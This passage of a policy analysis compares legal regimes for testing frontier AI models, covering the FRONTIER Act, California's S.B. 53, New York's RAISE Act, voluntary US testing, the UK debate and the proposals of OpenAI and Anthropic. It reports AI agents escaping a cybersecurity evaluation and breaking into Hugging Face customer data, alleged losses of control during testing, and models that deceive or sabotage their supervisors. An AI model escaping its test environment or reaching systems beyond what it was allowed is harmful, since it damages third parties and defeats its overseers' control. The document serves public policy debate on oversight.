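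The company has ten days to ask for a hearing and does so on day 12. The Secretary must decide by day 42 and has to show adequate evidence for the order, but the hearing takes place inside the department that issued it. Courts can't review a provisional order unless the company makes a constitutional claim. If the decision comes on day 42, the order lapses on day 49, so the Secretary has a week to replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding. Suppose the final order comes on day 45.

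The company can now sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court orders otherwise, and the judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Repairing the filter may be quicker. On day 60 the company shows that its new filter has withstood the attacks and asks the Secretary to lift the order. The Secretary has 14 days to answer and must lift the order if the company has met the stated conditions. The model goes on sale on day 74, about seven and a half weeks late.

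If the company can't repair the filter, the order expires on day 135 unless the Secretary renews it. Each renewal requires a new finding and lasts up to 90 days, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. Ignoring the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could face up to ten years in prison. For a model with a fault that nobody can fix, this amounts to a veto, although the government has to justify it again at least every 90 days.

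### Does somebody have to decide before launch?

In that case the verifier happened to test the right checkpoint at the right time. Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone, public or private, to decide before a release whether to block it. A company could launch several models between six-monthly reports, and the Act doesn't require it to tell its verifier that a launch is coming. Sexton also dislikes the extra step through the Commerce Secretary, which takes time and reintroduces political influence.

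*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a related criticism of an OpenAI blueprint that would also leave release decisions to developers. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but not for catastrophic ones. The Act partly addresses this with emergency orders, which OpenAI's blueprint lacks. The Act's supporters can also point out that the verifier works continuously and sets its own timetable above the six-month minimum, and that the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

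These powers depend on someone knowing when to use them. Congress could largely solve this problem without a veto by requiring the developer to give notice and obtain a signed opinion from its verifier before each major launch. The company could still launch after an unfavorable opinion, but the Secretary would have the opinion before the launch. Sexton would still want someone to have the duty to say no to a launch.

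### Verifiers who depend on their clients

The developer picks the verifier, and a verifier that reports too many problems may lose a very large client. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a conflict of interest. Finance has had the same problem for decades. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the banks that issued the securities, gave top ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The conflict would be worse in a market with only five clients, because a verifier working for two of them could lose half its income if one left.

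The Act addresses this mainly through the verifier's licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a suitable fix that the company failed to make. That gives verifiers a good reason to put the faults they find in writing. Congress's own auditors would also report to it each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

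Other provisions weaken the answer. The annual auditor's fee can't depend on its findings, but the Act contains no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. The Act also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection a small firm might refuse the work, but with this much it risks little beyond its licence. The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. But the largest catastrophes would exceed what an insurer could pay. Khan suggests the simpler remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Either could be added without changing the rest of the Act.

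### Why not use government staff?

Khan also objects that a private system may be unnecessary. Governments license outside assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves, as with the cloud-computing services that federal agencies buy. Roughly five frontier developers would not create that many assessments. Khan thinks government assessors could start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. They would also have easier access to the classified information that a test for weapons risks may need, which Sexton agrees would be cumbersome for private firms to get.

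Hadfield wants private verifiers to develop the missing tests, and argues in the Washington Examiner that the strongest independent work comes from small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal duty to hire verifiers would bring investment and talent into the field. Private firms can also pay more than the civil service. Khan notes that special hiring powers would let a government office recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap with industry. The workload may also grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, so Khan considers a mix of public and private assessors reasonable.

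However, five developers could support perhaps two or three serious verifiers, which weakens the argument that competition would improve test methods. A mixed system would suit such a small market better, with government staff testing for weapons risks and private verifiers judging each company's controls.

Any of these arrangements needs a working office in Washington. When the June draft appeared, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that without federal staff to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper". That draft authorised $100 million a year, but the July bill authorises no funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this omission. The largest developers have no duty to hire a verifier until the office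 can license one.

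## The case for publishing developers' own tests instead

Both positions so far depend on institutions that barely exist, either an agency able to judge a frontier model or a small market of licensed verifiers. A publication law needs neither, because developers already test their own models. Supporters want the law to make developers explain how they test, publish the results with each release and report serious incidents to the state, and to protect employees who raise an alarm. Customers, researchers, rival companies and prosecutors would put pressure on any developer whose tests looked weak.

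Supporters think the science of testing is too young for a legislature to write a test into law. If a statute barred the sale of any model that could solve a certain list of hacking tasks, developers might train their models to fail only those tasks, and legislators would need another bill to change the list. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes this view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

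### Trust but verify

California adopted this approach after a stronger bill failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, Newsom objected to rules not backed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify". S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was meant to put their recommendations into law.

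The fullest defence of the idea is Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may act too late to prevent harm. S.B. 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while legislators decide what to do. Under this approach, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get the means to check what the companies claim.

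Singer and colleagues think California has more to do. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps, and the first covers most of the "verify" half. S.B. 53 gives no state office the power or staff to test a model. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but dropped it before the final vote. The state therefore has to check companies' claims mainly through lawsuits and employees who come forward.

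### What the two laws require

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amended version much closer to California's law. The two laws now share whole paragraphs (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws; New York State Senate, 2026). They also use the definition of catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act later adopted.

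New York uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as S.B. 53, and a developer above both must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

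All developers above the compute threshold must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions. The larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Neither law requires developers to publish the test questions, the number of attempts or the logs. According to a California State Assembly analysis, S.B. 53 sets no standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company can therefore comply without hiring an outside tester, as long as it reports this.

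Companies may black out material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The state could presumably demand that version in an investigation, but neither law requires officials to routinely compare the two versions.

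The laws differ mainly in their reporting and enforcement.

| | S.B. 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
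| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protection |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Further duties | Need a new law | The office may add reporting and publication rules |

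In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the penalty clauses apply only to the larger developers. A company above the compute threshold but below the revenue line must publish its basic report and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no fine under these clauses if it fails to.

California's whistleblower rules cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal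 reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. CSIS calls the removal of similar protections from the RAISE Act "a missed opportunity".

It is also hard for outsiders to tell which companies the laws cover, because developers often keep their training compute secret. CSIS concluded from public estimates that S.B. 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, though others have probably passed the compute threshold without saying so. Under S.B. 53, the state's Department of Technology is to consider this problem when it recommends updates to the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by January 2027.

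### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026 a developer could ignore its own safety framework. Under both state laws, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it is following it. If the framework promises a certain safeguard for a certain class of model, the attorney general has to prove only that the model belonged to that class and that the company released it without the safeguard, not that the model was dangerous.

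The first public dispute came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. OpenAI rated the coding model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its supervisors or sabotages their work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in its tests. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.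 The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The episode supports both sides. An outside group with no access to the model found a possible breach within about a week by comparing two public documents, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But the argument depended on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written and on a test OpenAI had chosen. Under the law, companies have a reason to make vague promises, because they are less likely to break them. A company can also drop an awkward promise if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The ban on misleading claims exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

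### The record since January 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies twice a year, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that these frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who can stop a release. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and no test data on whether its models could automate AI research.

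Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table below shows the grades for the five American companies.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D | D- |

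All five did at least as well on sharing information as on assessing risk, and the three leaders did clearly better on sharing information. That fits the critics' worry that a company can report poor tests openly. The evidence is modest, since the letter grades reflect the reviewers' judgement and the institute campaigns for mandatory testing. The grades also can't isolate the effect of S.B. 53, which had been in force for only five months, though xAI fell from fourth place to seventh during that time.

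The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Publication made the retreat visible, but S.B. 53 does not address whether a company's changes strengthen or weaken its framework.

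In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and spent about two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, where they reached five customer datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that this triggered no disclosure rule. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only when it is catastrophic, which for property means more than $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI didn't have to publish a transparency report either, because that duty begins with release. It has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

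The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it, first in an announcement on 21 July and then in a longer account on 26 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks the company left out a good deal. He opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, of which it had disclosed 27. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling, Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published,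 according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

No court has ruled on any of this. If the figures hold up, the public saw at most a third of the incidents, and the state learned of the rest only after it began to investigate. Press accounts of the suit mention California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not S.B. 53, although a breach of another statute can support a claim of unfair competition. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but the state can also ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take back profits, which could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

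S.B. 53 may still produce the evidence its drafters wanted, but the public will see little of it. The law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, and New York's office will follow in 2028.

### Can disclosure replace outside testing?

Readers of a system card can't rerun the tests, because only the developer has the tasks, the logs and, often, a version of the model without safeguards. Even an honest summary can mislead, because the score depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of 40 hacking tasks on any one try will solve about 4 with one attempt at each, and about 26 with ten. A company could truthfully report either figure, and both state laws would let it leave out the number of attempts.

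The developer also decides what to test. If it never checks whether a model can sabotage its supervisors' work, its report will contain no bad results on that subject, and this would be hard to call a violation under a law that sets no standards for the tests. The ban on false statements doesn't help much either, because the report can leave out the risk without saying anything false. An outside evaluator with proper access could choose different tests, run more attempts and read what the company had blacked out. The developer's control over what gets tested is the weakest point in the case for disclosure alone.

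Defenders reply that a company has good reasons not to cheat. A false claim exposes it to action by the attorney general and under ordinary consumer law, and its own staff would know the claim was false. Rivals have the skill to spot a doubtful result and a commercial motive to publicise it. They can buy access to a model on the day it goes on sale and attack its safeguards, as one company apparently did with Fable 5 in June. Outside testing also depends on trusting the developer, since testers usually see only what it gives them. A publication law is already working in California, while the federal bills that would require outside review have not passed.

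This is a strong argument for passing a disclosure law now. It works well for claims about a product on sale, but much less well for anything that happens earlier. Rivals discover problems only after release, which is too late if the weights are public or someone has already used the model to do harm. They also can't examine a model that the company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a developer's own test environment. Anthropic, which proposed a transparency law of its own in 2025, now supports required outside testing as well. Until a law requires outside testing, a company's own safety staff are best placed to compare an internal model's test results with the company's account of them, and the RAISE Act doesn't protect them if they speak up.

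## The case for keeping outside testing voluntary

Someone can favor outside testing of frontier models and still see no need for a law, because developers already allow it. CAISI has agreements with five of them, and CSIS counts 20 leading companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. Meta, which isn't one of CAISI's five, gave METR access to its internal models in early 2026. On this view, a law would mostly add delay and paperwork to testing that companies accept voluntarily.

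President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Others hold similar views. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has advocated "permissionless innovation" for more than a decade, meaning that people may try new things by default and the law deals with harm afterwards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, wants the law to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that suit it.

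### What a mandate could spoil

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, says that a standard set of tests, applied the same way to every model, would be good for the industry, but that the tests should come from the free market. It expects that compulsory government tests before release would slow American developers relative to foreign rivals.

Tests go out of date quickly. Two of OpenAI's tools took only five hours to beat UK AISI's hardest hacking test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. This is a stronger objection to statutes that name particular tests than to laws that leave the choice to an agency or to licensed verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act does. It still has some force against agencies, because a federal agency usually needs many months to change a formal rule, while CAISI can change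 its tests at any time.

Voluntary testing may also make companies more candid. American pilots report their own mistakes to a NASA programme rather than to the FAA, which could take away their licences. A developer may be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards, and to discuss its faults, if the testers can't block the launch. The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic's models weakened this argument, because it showed that the government can act on a model's faults without any testing law. Developers therefore have some reason to be careful about what they show officials even if testing is voluntary.

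### How the American system took shape in 2026

The Trump administration considered a mandate before it settled on voluntary testing. In April Anthropic chose to limit Claude Mythos Preview to 50 organisations. When the company planned to admit another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Ng's editors noted that Anthropic hadn't said whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit access.

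In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an executive order that would allow frontier AI models to be released to the public only "after they've been proven safe". Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House, described the idea as a vetting scheme that would have banned the release of models judged unsafe. The administration announced a delay on 21 May, and Liccardo wrote the next day that it had quickly backtracked (Liccardo, 2026, *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*).

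The order came out in early June without the mandate. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. It gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The export directive against Anthropic followed about ten days later, under different powers.

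Officials continued to steer releases through the summer. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. That may be legally correct, but a company that may sell only to customers on an official list is not deciding freely how to launch its model.

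In early August the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies, reportedly including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, on the framework for carrying out the June order. The framework kept the window of up to 30 days, remained voluntary and might stay confidential, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*. Among other things, it covered the release of new models to the public and for export. Because the White House hadn't published it by September, outsiders couldn't check what companies agreed to by taking part.

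The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It added outside auditors or evaluators to the companies' promises, again without a statute to enforce them. Ten days later, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Congress had passed no law on frontier models that would enforce this requirement.

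| Step in 2026 | What it asked of companies | If a company declined |
|---|---|---|
| White House objection to wider access to Mythos Preview, spring | Anthropic should not admit another 70 organisations | Unclear |
| CAISI agreements, May | Access to models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | No legal penalty |
| Binding order under discussion, May | Proof of safety before release | No release; the administration never issued this version |
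| Executive order, June | Up to 30 days' access before release | No legal penalty, and no power to block the launch |
| Framework for hacking tests, August | Tests within the same window | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord, September | Outside auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty for staying out |

A company that signs the Accord and then ignores it takes a somewhat greater risk than one that never signs, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. But the commission would have to choose to bring a case against companies that the White House had just praised.

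The last column of the table also leaves out the government's other ways of hurting a company. Early in 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from selling to the government, after the company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Although that dispute had nothing to do with testing, a developer that depends on federal contracts and export permission has good reasons to agree when officials ask for early access. This pressure helps explain why so many companies cooperate, and it makes their cooperation a poor guide to what they would do under an administration that didn't care whether they cooperated.

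### Paying for harm afterwards

Opponents of a mandate argue that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to test even when testing is voluntary. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, that the failure caused the harm, and how large the loss was. A company that skipped obvious tests would have trouble arguing that it was careful, while one that invited good testers and fixed the problems they found would have a better defence. Under this approach, nobody has to decide in advance which tests are the right ones, and harmless models can go on sale without waiting for approval.

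Supporters of voluntary testing can point to California's suit against OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. S.B. 53 didn't cover the incident, but the state could still sue under older laws, including public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole public. If the state can prove its allegation of more than 80 losses of control, OpenAI will have difficulty presenting the break-in as a surprise. A rule requiring tests before release might well have missed the danger, since the agents escaped during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests.

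The case was unusually easy to bring, though, because OpenAI itself announced the break-in, and there was one known victim and one known source. Someone who loses money to a criminal using an AI model may never learn which model it was, or whether the crime would have failed without it. Courts are also often reluctant to make a supplier pay for a stranger's deliberate crime.

Suppose a careless release would cause $200 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $80 million would prevent it. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard. If victims can trace only a quarter of the harm to the model, the company expects to pay $50 million and saves money by skipping the safeguard. Courts could restore the incentive by dividing the proven loss by the share of the harm that victims can trace, which here means awarding four times the proven loss. But American courts set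 punitive damages mainly by how badly the defendant behaved, not by how hard the harm was to trace.

Lawsuits are also slow. California cities and counties began a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. A developer may replace its best model several times in one year. The threat of a suit can still affect decisions today, but a court may not decide what counts as reasonable testing until long after developers have stopped using the disputed methods. Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

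Liccardo proposes using the threat of lawsuits to encourage good safety practice. He thinks model testing is too unreliable to support conventional regulation. Under his bill, CAISI would identify the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and say which models met them. Those models would gain a safe harbour, meaning protection from state-law liability for that category. CAISI would raise the standard as practices improved. Developers could choose not to take part, but they would remain exposed to liability under the laws of 50 states.

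The safe harbour would give companies a much stronger reason to cooperate than a White House pledge does, and it wouldn't delay any release. But it depends on CAISI being able to tell which models are safest, the kind of judgement that Liccardo says testing can't yet support well. The best practice in an industry may also be inadequate. If CAISI certified a model that then did harm, the safe harbour would stop the victims from suing under state law, even though the tests had failed. If OpenAI had held such protection for cybersecurity in July, California might have had no case.

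### When a voluntary tester loses access

The main objection to relying on agreements is that the other side can end them at any time, as has happened to the UK AI Security Institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold back their new models, and that Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly reported that Anthropic released a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September without British testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day.

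A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The British institute, which Bloomberg calls the best-funded government body of its kind, had no enforceable right to access. It regained access in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher.

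Defenders of voluntary testing can fairly say that a government caused this gap, which closed within weeks. The companies had been cooperating until Washington intervened. But companies have also been slow to cooperate without government interference. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to models before release, months after promising at the 2023 summit to cooperate on testing.

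An American mandate would fix only part of the problem. It would give CAISI, or whichever body Congress chose, a right of access that no company could withdraw, but it would not help British testers unless Congress included them. A British mandate could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, but if the US government told a company to keep its model away from British testers, the company would probably comply and delay its British launch.

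### Britain argues with itself

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told the Doha Forum that "released models cannot be recalled", as Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. She asked AI companies, Chinese as well as American, to let independent testers examine their models before public release. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) reports that she wanted testers involved while the companies could still fix what they found. She wanted such testing to become normal, which a government could pursue with or without a law.

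The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain should not legally require independent testing before release. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also argued that a British law could achieve little alone because the United States and China dominate frontier development (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Officials also worry that a new regulator could cause UK AISI to lose the early access it has just recovered.

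The fear has some basis, since Meta withheld one of its Llama models from the European Union in 2024 and blamed unpredictable rules. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their models in the EU, whose AI Act puts heavier duties on them than anything Britain has proposed. Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it. September's events also count against Reynolds, because Britain's institute lost access even though the country had no testing law.

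Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He chairs the House of Commons committee that published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee said British law lacks statutory powers to access models, have safety claims independently verified, and stop a model, among other gaps.

The government seems to want more power than Reynolds's answer suggests. In October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This is compatible with Reynolds's position, because a discretionary power would not oblige every developer to submit every model. The clause could still put off the companies he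 fears losing, since a foreign developer may dislike an unpredictable inspection more than a routine test.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. If the United States adopted them too, developers would have no large market with looser rules to turn to, and Reynolds's main objection would be much weaker.

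## What the frontier developers have asked for

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each asked the US Congress to require outside scrutiny of the most capable models. They disagreed about whether a bad result should be able to stop a release, and each had already changed its position more than once. Their requests contrast with Jonathan Reynolds's fear that developers would keep their models out of a country that made outside tests compulsory.

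### OpenAI

The licensing agency that Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 would set standards for models and could take licences away. The standards would include specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would check whether each model met the standards. Six days later, Altman and two of OpenAI's other founders suggested an international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest AI projects.

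OpenAI then moved away from compulsory tests. In August 2024 it opposed S.B. 1047, a California bill that Newsom later vetoed, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership that would also exempt developers from state AI laws. On 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China, Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

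OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 falls between the two positions. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and test reports, protect their weights, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Most of this follows the California and New York laws. The main addition is a CAISI evaluation before public release, compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI would test both capabilities and safeguards and recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to launch, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically check things that a test before release can miss, such as the models a company uses internally.

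The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint doesn't define how much is enough. Congress would also set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded.

Suppose CAISI can run two evaluations at a time, each takes four weeks, and the legal limit is six weeks. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes two evaluations by week 4 and is halfway through two more when the limit expires, so three of the five models can launch without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. With six extra weeks, CAISI could finish all five, though the last developer would wait 12 weeks instead of six. Launches do come in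 clusters. OpenAI and Anthropic released three models between them on 22 September 2026.

The automatic release has a reasonable purpose. Without it, an underfunded office could hold up every new American model simply by being slow, and no official would have to justify the delay. Congress abandoned the same kind of default for new drugs in 1962, and such a default is harder to justify for a model that might help someone make a pathogen than for a routine chatbot update.

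The blueprint is more definite about overriding state law. Congress would adopt the main duties in the state laws and then bar states from regulating "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that Khan expects to cause years of litigation. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". California's law is already in force, but the methods for a CAISI evaluation of risks such as loss of control don't exist yet. If Congress displaced the state laws before those methods were ready, developers could spend some years with neither the old duties nor the full set of new ones. Khan also notes that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies, which could then shape the tests even without a formal say over them.

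On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that went further, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only after proving that their safeguards work. In *AI*, a newsletter commentary, Parekh (2026) notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. The essay doesn't contradict the June blueprint, but it leaves unclear whether OpenAI would accept a legal limit on training.

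### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before release. A year later, however, the company asked California legislators to drop provisions of S.B. 1047 that let the state act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In July 2025 the company proposed a national transparency law, and that September it endorsed California's S.B. 53.

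Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, argued that capabilities were growing too quickly for transparency alone to be enough, citing the thousands of serious software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The company wanted the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published on 10 June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Unlike S.B. 53, the framework would also cover a company with little revenue if it spent enough on AI research and development.

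These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on their overall risk every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question its staff, and publish a review that includes whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. A shared industry fund could pay the evaluators.

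This part of the framework does not tie evaluations to launch dates. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, so a company could release a new model between reviews, relying on its own tests. OpenAI's proposal would require an outside test before a major release but give nobody the power to act on a bad result. Anthropic's would create that power without requiring a test of each new model before release. A law that combined the two proposals would come close to the approval system in the SAFE AI Act.

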